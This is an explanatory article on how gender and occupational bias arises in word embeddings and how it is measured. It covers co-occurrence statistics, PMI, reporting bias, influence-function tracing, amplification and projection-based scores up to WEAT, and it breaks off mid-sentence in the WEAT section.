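# Gender and Occupational Bias in Word Embeddings

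## Word vectors and what counts as bias in them

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program computes the numbers from the contexts in which the word appears in a large body of text, so words used in similar ways get similar lists. Search engines, résumé-matching tools and language models use such representations. The numbers also reflect how people write about women and men. In a well-known set of vectors, "nurse" and "receptionist" are closer to "she", while "architect" and "financier" are closer to "he", although none of these jobs is by definition restricted to one sex. Researchers who study gender and occupational bias measure such associations, trace them into software built on the vectors, and try to remove them.

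The subject drew attention when Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) reported in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that a popular embedding completed the analogy in the title, even though it was trained on Google News, where many of the writers were professional journalists. Other researchers had already proposed using word embeddings for web search and for parsing CVs, so a stereotype in the vectors could affect decisions about real people.

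### A word as a point in space

In 1957, before embedding software existed, the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues described words by three ratings: how pleasant a word is, how much emotion it stirs, and how much control it suggests. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), "heartbreak" becomes the point (2.5, 5.7, 3.6) in a three-dimensional space. A modern embedding has between 50 and 1,000 numbers per word, often 300, and no person assigns them, so a single number no longer has a clear meaning. The vector for "nurse" has no "gender" entry, so anyone who wants to know about gender has to compare vectors.

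The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors v and w:

$$\cos(v,w)=\frac{v\cdot w}{|v|\,|w|}=\frac{\sum_i v_i w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Jurafsky and Martin work through a case with very simple vectors, which only count how often three other words turn up nearby in Wikipedia:

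| | near "pie" | near "data" | near "computer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

For "cherry" and "information", the numerator is 442×5 + 8×3,982 + 2×3,325 = 40,716. Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors, about 442 and 5,188, gives a cosine of 0.018, so the words are almost unrelated. The same calculation for "digital" and "information" gives 0.996. Dividing by length matters because common words have longer count vectors. "Information" has roughly twice the counts of "digital" here, but that difference in length doesn't affect the cosine.

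Two words can have a high cosine similarity because their meanings are alike or because the things they name are related. Coffee and a cup share almost no features, but people often mention them together, as they do a surgeon and a scalpel. When "nurse" lies near "woman", the vectors show that the two words appear in similar contexts, but not why.

The difference between two word vectors can also represent a relation between the words. The vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to "queen", because the difference between "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen". Similarly, "Paris" minus "France" plus "Italy" is close to "Rome". But Jurafsky and Martin warn that the nearest word to the computed point is usually one of the three input words or a variant of it, so programs have to exclude those explicitly. For example, the nearest word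 to "red" minus "cherry" plus "potato" is "potato" or "potatoes", rather than the expected "brown". The arithmetic works well for frequent words and for some relations, such as countries and their capitals, and worse for others. Researchers use it to define a gender direction, which is the difference between "she" and "he" or a combination of several such pairs.

### Static, contextual and text embeddings

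A static embedding gives each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence the word appears in. This is a weakness for words with several meanings, such as "mouse", because the rodent and the computer device share a vector. The best-known methods for making static embeddings are word2vec, GloVe and fastText. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) lists a GloVe set with 400,000 words, learned from 6 billion words and other tokens of text, and the Google News word2vec set with 3 million words and phrases, learned from about 100 billion.

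A contextual embedding removes that weakness because the vector depends on the sentence around the word. "Mouse" gets one vector in a sentence about cheese and another in a sentence about keyboards. BERT, a language model from Google, produces contextual embeddings, and so do the large language models behind today's chatbots.

A text embedding is one vector for a whole sentence or document. A common way to make one is to run the text through a contextual model, average the vectors of its words and scale the average to length one. EmbeddingGemma, a small open model from Google, turns a text into 768 numbers this way. The method also works, more crudely, with static vectors, so the categories overlap a little.

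Research has moved a long way towards contextual and text embeddings. Nguyen, Sai and Nguyen (2026), in *Tracing the Evolution of Word Embedding Techniques in Natural Language Processing*, collected 149 papers that introduced or improved an embedding method. After the release of the language model GPT-3 in 2020, the odds that such a paper dealt with contextual or text embeddings were 6.4 times what they had been before. Their sample leaves out papers that merely use embeddings, so it is a better guide to new methods than to use. Static vectors are still used, mainly as a research tool. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026), a study of how meaning moves through a text, used GloVe because it gives each word a single vector, so the researchers could shuffle the words of a book and know that only the order had changed. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025),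 in *A New Pair of GloVes*, trained a fresh set because the 2014 vectors had no entry for "covid". They see a continuing role for static vectors in interpretability work, in languages or fields with little data, and in programs that must run with little computing power. Static vectors are useful for studying bias for a similar reason, since each word has a single gender association that anyone can check by downloading the file.

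Contextual embeddings are now used mostly inside language models, as intermediate steps users never see. Text embeddings have more visible uses, such as search. LinkedIn's search for jobs and people encodes the query and up to 1.3 billion documents as vectors, then retrieves the 1,000 highest-scoring documents. The score starts from cosine similarity and can add signals such as how closely two members are connected. A small language model then reorders the top 250. Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues (2026) call embeddings from large language models the dominant approach to large-scale search by meaning in *Semantic Search At LinkedIn*.

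Résumé matching works much the same way. *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (2026), by Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, describes a pipeline in which a language model first rewrites job orders and résumés into the same short fields, such as role, skills and education. The system embeds both, ranks candidates once by vector similarity and once by keyword match, and merges the two rankings. It also filters for distance, availability and certificates. *Synapse* (2026), a research system, searches for jobs instead of candidates. It embeds a résumé, retrieves the 25 closest of about 120,000 LinkedIn postings, and reranks those.

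In each of these systems, cosine similarity helps select the people or items on the first list, and other components then reorder or shorten it. A gender association in the vectors could keep a candidate off that list, and reranking could not bring her back. The later components could also remove the association's effect.

### Words with a gender and words without one

A word's gender association is how much closer its vector lies to female words than to male words, or the reverse. "Nurse" is close to "woman", but it is also fairly close to "man", since all three words refer to people. According to Bolukbasi and colleagues, only a difference between the two distances suggests bias, not closeness to either word alone.

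Many words should be closer to one gender than the other. "Mother", "sister" and "businesswoman" refer to women by definition. A vector that placed "mother" midway between the sexes would lose part of the word's meaning, and a translation program or search engine that used it would work less well. "Nurse", "CEO" and "flight attendant" refer to whoever does the job. Their definitions leave gender open, so a lean in their vectors must come from who does the work or from how people write about those who do. Research on occupational bias therefore studies the neutral words and uses the gendered ones as reference points. When Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations from most female to most male, they left out "businesswoman" and other titles whose spelling shows the gender. They also asked crowd workers for two lists, one of words gendered by definition, such as "waitress" and "menswear",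 and one of words associated with a gender by stereotype, such as "sewing" and "football".

The line between gendered and neutral words is not always clear. "Actor" covers everyone who acts, or only the men, depending on whether the writer also uses "actress". "Grandfather" is a male relative, but also a verb meaning to exempt someone from a new rule. Whether a word should be neutral also depends partly on what the vectors are used for. Bolukbasi and colleagues measure bias over the words that should be neutral for the application in question. A historian studying how newspapers of the 1950s wrote about nurses needs the gender association in the vector as evidence, but the same association is a defect in a hiring tool.

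Their study also covers only female and male, and any measure built from pairs such as "she" and "he" likewise leaves out people who are neither.

### Stereotypes and two kinds of harm

An association is a property of the vectors and need not match a stereotype, which is a bias that many people in a group share. The vectors may reflect a quirk of one newspaper that no reader shares, or omit a prejudice that people hold but seldom write down.

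Stereotypes need not be hostile either. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) count flattering and neutral generalisations as stereotypes, because these also present members of a group as similar to one another and different from everyone else. Flattering stereotypes can still do harm. If, as Bolukbasi and colleagues note, "attractive" moves closer to women and "professional" moves away, women lose more than they gain.

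Researchers divide the resulting harms into two kinds, allocative and representational. Allocative harm means giving a group less of something, such as job interviews, credit or pay. Representational harm means depicting a group in a demeaning, stereotyped or incomplete way, which includes leaving it out. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech software, distinguishes harms affecting tangible resources and opportunities from those affecting a group's social standing.

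One system can cause both allocative and representational harm. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine someone searching a university's website for doctoral students in computer science, where the directory has 127 pages that differ only in the student's name. If the search engine uses an embedding that places computing terms closer to male names, it ranks John's page above Mary's. Mary becomes harder to find and may miss an offer, which would be allocative harm. The person searching sees a first screen full of men and comes away with a skewed idea of who studies computer science, which would be representational harm. The case is hypothetical, and it would take evidence to show whether real systems behave this way.

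Scholars differ on where representational harm begins. Jurafsky and Martin count prejudiced associations in embeddings as a representational harm in themselves. For Corvi and colleagues, who write about systems that generate text, a harm is an effect in the world, which occurs when an output entrenches a social hierarchy that distributes status and opportunity unequally. Applied to embeddings, their account implies that a skewed vector nobody has used has not yet harmed anyone. This stricter reading seems more useful for weighing evidence, because it requires researchers to explain how a skewed vector comes to affect people. Researchers have often skipped that explanation. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and found their motivations often vague and inconsistent, with little reasoning about what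 was wrong and for whom. Embeddings were the most common subject, with 54 papers.

### Association scores and outcome measures

Bias can be measured in the word vectors themselves or in the behavior of a finished system that uses them. An association score is any measure of bias in the vectors, such as the difference between the cosine of "nurse" with "she" and its cosine with "he". An outcome measure assesses what the system does, such as which applicants it ranks highest. The literature calls association scores "intrinsic" and outcome measures "extrinsic". These terms come from the general evaluation of embeddings, where Jurafsky and Martin consider extrinsic measures more important.

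In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) took both sorts of measurement on the same 24,000 synthetic résumé profiles. They encoded the short biography in each profile with nine embedding models, from GloVe to OpenAI's text embeddings. To measure the vectors, they trained a classifier to guess each candidate's gender from the encoded biography and the profile's competency ratings. More accurate guesses mean that the representation contains more information about gender, a property known as gender leakage. Even after names, pronouns and titles were removed, the classifier was right at least roughly three-quarters of the time, compared with half by chance.

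To measure bias in outcomes, the researchers trained a second model to predict a hiring score and looked at its top 100 candidates. One measure is the ratio of the less frequent gender to the more frequent one, so a list of 40 women and 60 men scores 0.67 and an even list scores 1. Another is the recall gap, the difference between the shares of the best men and the best women that the model finds. The researchers can compute it because the synthetic data include scores free of gender bias, which identify the 100 best candidates. If the model found 45 of 50 such men and 35 of 50 such women, the gap would be 20 percentage points. An even list can still have a large recall gap, since the women on it may not be among the best candidates. The recall gap is hard to compute outside a laboratory because real employers have no unbiased scores to compare with.

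An association score needs only a file of vectors and a few lists of words, so it is much easier to obtain than an outcome measure, which needs a working system, a task and data on the people it affects. But it cannot simply replace an outcome measure. A hiring model may not use the gender information in its vectors. A model trained on past scores that favoured men can also learn to mark down other details in a CV that correlate with being a woman, even if "nurse" and "CEO" are each exactly halfway between "she" and "he" in its vectors.

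## How training text puts gender into occupation words

Any gender in the vector for "nurse" comes from the training text or from the way the embedding program compresses that text into numbers, because the program has no dictionary and no list of who does which job.

### From sentences to vectors

The program moves through the text word by word and pairs each word with its neighbours inside a context window, a fixed number of words on either side. In "the nurse finished her shift at midnight", a two-word window pairs "nurse" with "the", "finished" and "her". A five-word window adds "shift", "at" and "midnight". The program counts the pairs over the whole corpus, or body of text, in a co-occurrence table with a row for each word and a column for each context word. Each cell holds the number of times the two appeared together.

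GloVe builds this table first and fits vectors to it. Word2vec skips the table and learns from the pairs one at a time. Its skip-gram method trains vectors to predict the words in the window from the word in the middle. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, write the goal as making this average as large as possible:

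$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\sum_{-m\le j\le m,\;j\ne 0}\log p(w_{t+j}\mid w_t)$$

Here T is the number of words in the text and m is the window size. Every word has two vectors, v for its appearances in the middle of the window and u for its appearances as context. A large dot product between the middle word's v and a context word's u means a high predicted probability.

Computing that probability exactly would take a dot product with every word in the vocabulary at every step. Mikolov and his co-authors therefore substituted an easier task, negative sampling. For each real pair of a word w and a context c, the program draws k random words as fake contexts and learns to tell the real one from the fakes:

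$$\log\sigma(v_w\cdot u_c)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}_{n_i\sim P_n}\big[\log\sigma(-v_w\cdot u_{n_i})\big]$$

The function σ(x) = 1/(1+e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The first term grows when the real pair has a large dot product, and the second grows when the fake pairs have small ones. So each time "her" appears near "nurse", training moves the vector for "nurse" slightly towards the context vector for "her". Mikolov and colleagues used 5 to 20 fake pairs per real pair for small corpora and 2 to 5 for large ones. They also removed many occurrences of very common words before training. At their usual setting, a word that makes up 0.1% of the text loses nine in ten of its occurrences, so common pronouns lose many of theirs too.

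GloVe's objective works on the finished table. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, minimise

$$J=\sum_{i,j} f(X_{ij})\,\big(v_i\cdot u_j+b_i+c_j-\log X_{ij}\big)^2$$

where X is the count in a cell and b and c are offsets that the program learns for each word. The weight f rises with the count as (X/100)^0.75 and stops at 1. A pair seen 10 times has a weight of 0.18 and any pair seen 100 times or more has full weight.

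The reasoning behind this formula also explains why a gender direction exists at all. Pennington and his co-authors noticed that ratios of probabilities separate meanings better than the probabilities do. In a corpus of 6 billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely near "ice" as near "steam", while for "gas" the ratio was 0.085. For "water" and "fashion", which don't distinguish the two, it was close to 1. They built the model so that differences between vectors represent such ratios. Put "woman" and "man" in place of "ice" and "steam", and the same reasoning gives, apart from a constant that is the same for every word k,

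$$(v_{\text{woman}}-v_{\text{man}})\cdot u_k\approx\log\frac{P(k\mid\text{woman})}{P(k\mid\text{man})}$$

If "nurse" is more likely to appear near "woman" than near "man", its context vector has to point partly in the direction from "man" to "woman", even though no one designed the model with gender in mind.

### The table behind skip-gram

In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that skip-gram with negative sampling is also fitting a table, although it never writes one down. The cells of that table hold pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance:

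$$\text{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{\#(w,c)\cdot|D|}{\#(w)\cdot\#(c)}$$

The symbol # stands for a count and |D| for the total number of pairs. Take a pair that occurs 80 times when chance predicts 10, with five fakes per real pair. Over the whole training run the program meets it 80 times as a real pair and about 50 times as a fake. The best estimate that it is real is 80/130, and the dot product that yields this probability is log(80/50), which equals log 8 − log 5. The general result is

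$$v_w\cdot u_c=\text{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$$

"Factorizing" the shifted PMI table means finding two sets of short vectors whose dot products reproduce its cells. The equation holds exactly only if the vectors are long enough to reproduce every cell, which they usually aren't. When Levy and Goldberg trained on English Wikipedia with five fakes per pair, the objective was 39% away from its optimum with 100 numbers per word and 7% away with 1,000. The method allows larger errors on rare pairs than on frequent ones. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings*, a 2024 comparison, also relates GloVe to the PMI table, so the two best-known methods draw on much the same information.

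### How "nurse" gets close to "woman"

Two words can end up close because they often occur together (first-order co-occurrence) or because they occur with the same other words (second-order co-occurrence). The difference matters for occupations. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", yet the vector for "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male".

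The invented counts below show how both can be true. Chance predicts 10 co-occurrences for every cell, and the PMI is in brackets. The logarithms are base 2 to keep the numbers whole, and there is one fake pair for each real pair so that the shift is zero.

| | near "male" | near "female" | near "midwife" | near "pregnant" | near "sergeant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 40 (2) | 10 (0) | 80 (3) | 40 (2) | 20 (1) |
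| woman | 10 (0) | 20 (1) | 40 (2) | 80 (3) | 5 (−1) |
| man | 20 (1) | 10 (0) | 5 (−1) | 5 (−1) | 40 (2) |

"Nurse" is closer to "woman" than to "man" in the table, even though it occurs four times as often with "male" as with "female". Multiplying the PMI rows for "nurse" and "woman" cell by cell and adding the products gives 0 + 0 + 6 + 6 − 1 = 11, and dividing by the product of the rows' lengths gives a cosine of 0.67. For "nurse" and "man", the sum is 2 + 0 − 3 − 2 + 2 = −1 and the cosine is −0.09. This result depends on the columns for "midwife" and "pregnant". Without them, the cosines would be −0.32 with "woman" and 0.80 with "man". The table doesn't count how often "nurse" and "woman" occur together, so the two words can be similar without ever sharing a sentence.

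A real table has many thousands of columns, and training compresses each row into a vector of a few hundred numbers. Words with similar rows therefore tend to get similar vectors, although Levy and Goldberg knew of no formal proof that skip-gram guarantees this.

*Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence* (Rekabsaz, West and colleagues, 2018) identified the context words that contribute most to the gender associations of occupation words in vectors trained on Wikipedia. For "nurse", the five strongest on the female side were "midwife", "nurse", "matron", "nursing" and "Filipina", and on the male side "enlisted", "surgeon", "sergeant", "apprenticed" and "electrician". "Housekeeper" was associated with women through "matron", "midwife", "nurse", "maid" and "governess". Occupations therefore pick up gender associations from one another, so a job that shares vocabulary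 with nursing takes on some of nursing's association with women, regardless of who does the job.

### Leaving the expected unsaid

People write "male nurse" because a male nurse is the exception. They leave out "female" when readers already expect a nurse to be a woman. Gordon and Van Durme's *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) gave the name "reporting bias" to this mismatch between how often people write about something and how often it happens. One of their examples, repeated in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022), is that news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) reports that "green banana" is much more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of scanned books.

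*The World of an Octopus* (2021) connects the habit to the philosopher Paul Grice's rule of conversation that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. The study also found the pattern in large text corpora, where objects with one typical colour came with a colour word less often than objects whose colour varies.

An omission distorts the result less when the missing fact shows up elsewhere. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) finds that models trained on captioned images learn colours fairly easily even where captions omit them, because black looks much the same on shoes and on a horse. "Before" is harder to learn because "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, so examples of one are little help with the other. The gender of nurses seems closer to the case of colour. Writers drop "female", but they still write "her shift" and mention midwives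 and maternity wards. Second-order co-occurrence captures those traces, which is why Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that embeddings can overcome reporting bias in some cases.

Their argument is right about the pair "male nurse" and "female nurse", but it doesn't show that direct counts are useless. Rekabsaz and colleagues measured direct co-occurrence with a wider list of gendered words, such as "she", "woman" and "girl", and their results tracked the share of women in US occupations more closely than most of the usual vector comparisons did. This worked even with plain PMI tables, without trained vectors. Writers use gendered pronouns even when they aren't trying to point out gender, so pronouns are less affected by reporting bias than the adjectives "male" and "female". The worked table above exaggerates the problem because it has columns for the adjectives but none for "she" and "he".

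### Tracing a bias score to single documents

If the association comes from the text, removing the right documents should change it. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, worked out how much each document contributes to the bias. They define a document's contribution as the bias score of vectors trained on the whole corpus minus the score of vectors trained without that document. Their main score is the effect size of the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which they use to compare how strongly science and arts words are associated with male and female words. The score therefore covers fields of work and study, not job titles.

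Retraining once for every document was out of the question, since one of the two corpora had 1.4 million of them. They used influence functions instead, a technique from statistics that estimates how a fitted model would shift if some of its data changed. For GloVe the estimate is

$$\tilde v_i\approx v_i-\frac{1}{V}H_i^{-1}\big[\nabla L(\tilde X_i)-\nabla L(X_i)\big]$$

where X_i is the row of counts for word i, the tilde marks values after the removal, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The bracket holds the change in the slope of the training error when the document's counts disappear. H_i describes how sharply the error curves around the trained vector, so it determines how far the vector moves in response. To make this affordable, Brunet and colleagues treated the context vectors and offsets as fixed. Each word's vector then moves independently of the others, and a computer has to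 update only the test words that occur in the document.

The smaller corpus was Simple English Wikipedia, with 29,344 articles and 17 million words. The larger was 20 years of the New York Times, with 976 million words. Before any removal the science and arts score was 0.96 on Wikipedia and 1.14 on the Times, both with science on the male side. The researchers then removed whole sets of documents and retrained, because a typical document's effect disappears in the random variation between training runs. Their estimates tracked the measured changes very closely, with r² of at least 0.985. These are the measured changes on Wikipedia:

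| Documents removed | Chosen to lower the score | Chosen to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −40% | +32% |
| 30 | −57% | +53% |
| 100 | −147% | +79% |
| 300 | −187% | +84% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the association reversed and science words moved to the female side. Removing 1,000 articles from the Times corpus, or 0.07% of it, was enough to cause this reversal. The researchers had not used word2vec to choose the articles, but removing the 10,000 most influential, still under 1% of the corpus, also cut the word2vec score from 1.35 to 0.11 without a significant loss of accuracy on analogies. Removing randomly chosen sets of articles almost never made a significant difference.

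Many of the influential articles are unsurprising. Obituaries of male astronomers and a list of almost exclusively male scientists joining an academy raised the score, while an article on the glass ceiling for women in astronomy lowered it. Several reports on oestrogen studies also lowered it, presumably because they put female words next to scientific ones, although they contain little about who does science. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only synonyms, and affected the score through second-order co-occurrence.

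A large share of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists. A rare word has few contexts, so a handful of articles can shift its vector a long way, and the score averages over only eight words per list. The result therefore partly reflects how fragile the score is, a weakness Brunet and colleagues point out, and doesn't show that 0.07% of the Times holds most of its gender bias. It does show that the association depends on identifiable text, but removing a few hundred documents to fix one score could leave the rest of the vocabulary largely unchanged.

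### Where the skew in the text comes from

Text can associate an occupation with men without containing a single prejudiced sentence. One way this happens is that the ratio of men to women mentioned varies by subject, as when a newspaper's science pages are mostly about men and its health pages are evenly split. The academy list in the Times is an example. A surplus of men that is the same on every subject does not have this effect. If a newspaper mentions men three times as often as women on every subject, the surplus cancels because PMI divides by the overall frequency of "he" and of "she", and no occupation is associated more with either gender.

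The sex ratio in each job also affects the text. About 90% of nurses in the United States are women, so accurate reporting will put "her" near "nurse" far more often than "his". *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) found a correlation of 0.57 between the gender associations of 62 occupation words and the sex ratio in those jobs in Britain, which leaves much of the variation unexplained.

Gender also enters the text through how writers describe people. Bolukbasi and colleagues cite research finding that Wikipedia articles about women more often emphasised their gender, their husbands and their husbands' jobs. Such an article does little to the vector for "surgeon", even if its subject is a surgeon, but it moves the female words towards family vocabulary, which makes every domestic occupation look more female by comparison. Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word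 Embeddings*, found a related pattern in vectors trained on web text, where adjectives and adverbs were typical of the words closest to women and verbs were more typical of those closest to men.

Word frequency is harder to interpret. Caliskan and colleagues report that 77% of the 1,000 most frequent words in a GloVe vocabulary are closer to men than to women. The share falls to 65% for the top 10,000 and 55% for the top 100,000. A common job title may therefore lean male partly for the same reasons other common words do. Some of the pattern could also come from how closeness is measured. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, prove that under idealised conditions a neutral word has equal cosines with two gender words only if those two are equally frequent, because a vector's length depends on the word's frequency and cosine divides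 by length.

These causes need different remedies. Hiring more male nurses would eventually change the text about nursing, but not the biographies that dwell on women's husbands. The vector for "nurse" combines the effects of all these causes, and we can't tell from the vector alone how much each contributed.

### Reflecting and amplifying

Many papers say that embeddings amplify bias as well as reflect it. Bolukbasi and colleagues say so in their introduction and illustrate it with an imaginary search engine that ranks John's page above Mary's. The word "amplify" covers several claims that need different evidence.

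It could mean that the vectors are more gendered than the text they came from. To test this, one has to measure text and vectors on the same scale, and Ethayarajh and colleagues found a way to do it. Since skip-gram fits a PMI table, they could calculate how far each word would lie along the gender direction if the fit were perfect, then compare that with where it lies in vectors trained on Wikipedia. Negative numbers are female:

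| | Expected from the text | In the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| housekeeper | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| architect | −0.063 | 0.162 |
| average strength, 68 stereotyped words | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| average strength, 164 words gendered by definition | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| average strength, 200 neutral words | 0.125 | 0.119 |

Training barely changed the gender association of neutral words but strengthened that of stereotyped words by nearly 80% on average. "Doctor" became less gendered, and "architect" switched from one gender to the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues' explanation is again second-order co-occurrence. The program has too few numbers to reproduce every cell of the co-occurrence table, so it places words with similar contexts closer together than their direct co-occurrence justifies.

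This is good evidence that amplification in this sense happens, but its size is less certain. The researchers estimated two of the constants in the calculation and took the stereotyped words from analogies that an earlier embedding had produced. Words chosen because they looked gendered in one set of vectors are likely to look gendered in another, even one trained on a different corpus, and that could inflate the average. Rekabsaz and colleagues found that their direct measure gave "nurse" and "housekeeper" a stronger female association than the vector comparison did. This isn't clear evidence against amplification, because they reconstructed the direct co-occurrences from trained vectors and rescaled both measures, so their comparison can't separate the association in the text from what training added.

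"Amplify" could also mean that the vectors exaggerate the real division of labour. A correlation with employment figures can't test this, because it would stay the same if every association doubled. A test would need to convert each occupation word's position on the gender direction into a predicted percentage of women, then check whether the predictions are more extreme than the real percentages.

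The search example involves a stronger claim, that software built on the vectors treats people more unequally than it otherwise would. Even vectors that accurately reflect the text could have this effect if they replaced a fairer way of ranking pages. Software can also ignore the gender in its vectors, so testing the claim requires running the same system with and without the embedding and comparing where people appear in the results. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that this unequal treatment would widen the gender gap in computer science. To test that, researchers would also have to follow the people affected and find out whether they missed out on jobs because they ranked lower.

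## Measuring the gender association of a word

Brunet et al. and Ethayarajh et al. measured a word's gender association with different formulas, and a result from one may not hold under the other. Both formulas start from how much closer the word is to female words than to male words. They differ in which gendered words they use and how they scale the difference, and either choice can change an occupation's measured association from male to female.

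### Projection on a gender direction

The simplest score needs one pair of words. Subtract the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" and take the dot product of the result with the vector for an occupation, w. If all the vectors have length one,

$$w\cdot(v_{\text{she}}-v_{\text{he}})=\cos(w,\text{she})-\cos(w,\text{he})$$

The score is positive for words closer to "she" and negative for words closer to "he". Apart from a constant factor, it is the projection of w onto the line from "he" to "she", which is how far the vector reaches along that line.

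Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations this way, but a single pair of words is an unreliable basis for a general measure. "Man", for example, is also a verb and an exclamation, and it can mean people of either sex. The researchers therefore combined ten pairs: she–he, her–his, herself–himself, mother–father, daughter–son, Mary–John, woman–man, girl–boy, gal–guy and female–male. The ten differences do not all point the same way, because the words in each pair differ in more than gender. The researchers therefore used principal component analysis, which finds the direction that accounts for as much as possible of the variation in a set of vectors.

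Suppose vectors had only two numbers, and three pairs differed by (4, 1), (4, −1) and (3, 0). The squares of the first numbers add up to 41 and the squares of the second numbers to 2. The horizontal direction accounts for 41/43, or about 95%, of the total and is the first principal component. The rest is specific to individual pairs. In the Google News vectors, one component likewise accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences, which doesn't happen with ten random vectors. That component, scaled to length one, is the gender direction, g.

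Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked each pair against words that crowd workers had listed as female or male. Whether a word was closer to "she" or "he" matched the workers' label for 92% of words gendered by definition and 89% of stereotyped words. The match was only 75% for Mary–John on words gendered by definition and for female–male on stereotyped words.

A score slightly above zero is weak evidence that a word leans female. Even the word "male" has a positive projection, which puts it on the female side of the scale, although "female" scores higher. Bolukbasi and colleagues guess that phrases such as "male nurse" may be responsible.

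To score a whole set N of words that ought to be neutral, they average the size of the projections:

$$\text{DirectBias}_c=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}|\cos(w,g)|^c$$

The absolute value keeps the opposite gender associations of "nurse" and "architect" from cancelling each other out. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. At c = 0, any word that isn't exactly perpendicular to g counts as fully biased, which might suit a search engine that must not favour John's page over Mary's even slightly. At c = 1, each word counts in proportion to the strength of its gender association.

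For 327 occupations and c = 1, DirectBias was 0.08. Bolukbasi and colleagues took this as confirmation that many occupation words have a substantial gender component, but the number is hard to judge alone. A cosine of 0.08 corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees, which is close to a right angle, but random vectors in 300 dimensions would average only about 0.046. The comparison is rough because word vectors don't fill their space evenly, but it suggests that the average occupation word has a real though modest gender lean. The average also doesn't distinguish a slight lean in every occupation from a strong lean in a few.

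### Indirect bias

If every gendered word, such as "she" or "mother", were deleted from the vocabulary, these scores could not be computed, but occupations could still cluster by gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for such clustering by drawing a line between two neutral words, "softball" and "football", and finding the occupations furthest towards each end. The five nearest the softball end were pitcher, bookkeeper, receptionist, registered nurse and waitress. Pitchers play softball, but receptionists have no obvious connection with it, so "receptionist" may be near that end because both words are associated with women.

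Their measure of indirect bias, β, estimates how much of the similarity between two words comes from gender. It splits each vector into a part along g and a remainder, marked ⊥, and asks how much of the cosine disappears when only the remainders are left:

$$\beta(w,v)=\frac{1}{w\cdot v}\left(w\cdot v-\frac{w_\perp\cdot v_\perp}{|w_\perp|\,|v_\perp|}\right)$$

Suppose two hypothetical words have a cosine of 0.30 and projections on g of 0.40 and 0.50. Gender contributes 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 to the cosine, which leaves 0.10. Without their gender components, the vectors have lengths of about 0.92 and 0.87, so rescaling them to length one raises the 0.10 to about 0.126. β is the proportional fall in the cosine from 0.30 to 0.126, or 58%.

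When paired with "softball", "receptionist" had a β of 67%, "waitress" 35%, "registered nurse" 29% and "bookkeeper" 20%. For "pitcher" it was −1%, so removing gender made "pitcher" and "softball" very slightly more similar. When paired with "football", "footballer" had a β of 2%, "businessman" 31% and "maestro" 42%.

These figures fit common sense, but β is a share of the similarity between two words, so it can be large even when the similarity is small. It also doesn't establish a cause. "Mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male in these vectors, so the formula can attribute part of their similarity to gender, even though their shared subject matter is enough to explain it. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth to check the measure against.

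### WEAT, with a worked example

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, *Science*, 2017) introduced WEAT as a counterpart to the Implicit Association Test, a psychology experiment in which people pair concepts as fast as they can. People respond much faster when the two concepts seem similar to them. WEAT replaces reaction time with cosine similarity.

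It needs two lists of target words, X and Y, and two lists of attribute words, A and B. Here X and Y are job titles, A is a list of female words and B a list of male words. Lists are better than single words because many words have several meanings, and an average dilutes the irrelevant ones. Each target word gets an association score:

$$s(w,A,B)=\underset{a\in A}{\text{mean}}\cos(w,a)-\underset{b\in B}{\text{mean}}\cos(w,b)$$

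If A contains only "she" and B only "he", this is the projection score again. The test statistic is the total of the scores for the words in X minus the total for the words in Y.

The effect size uses averages instead of sums, and divides by the standard deviation of the scores over both target lists together:

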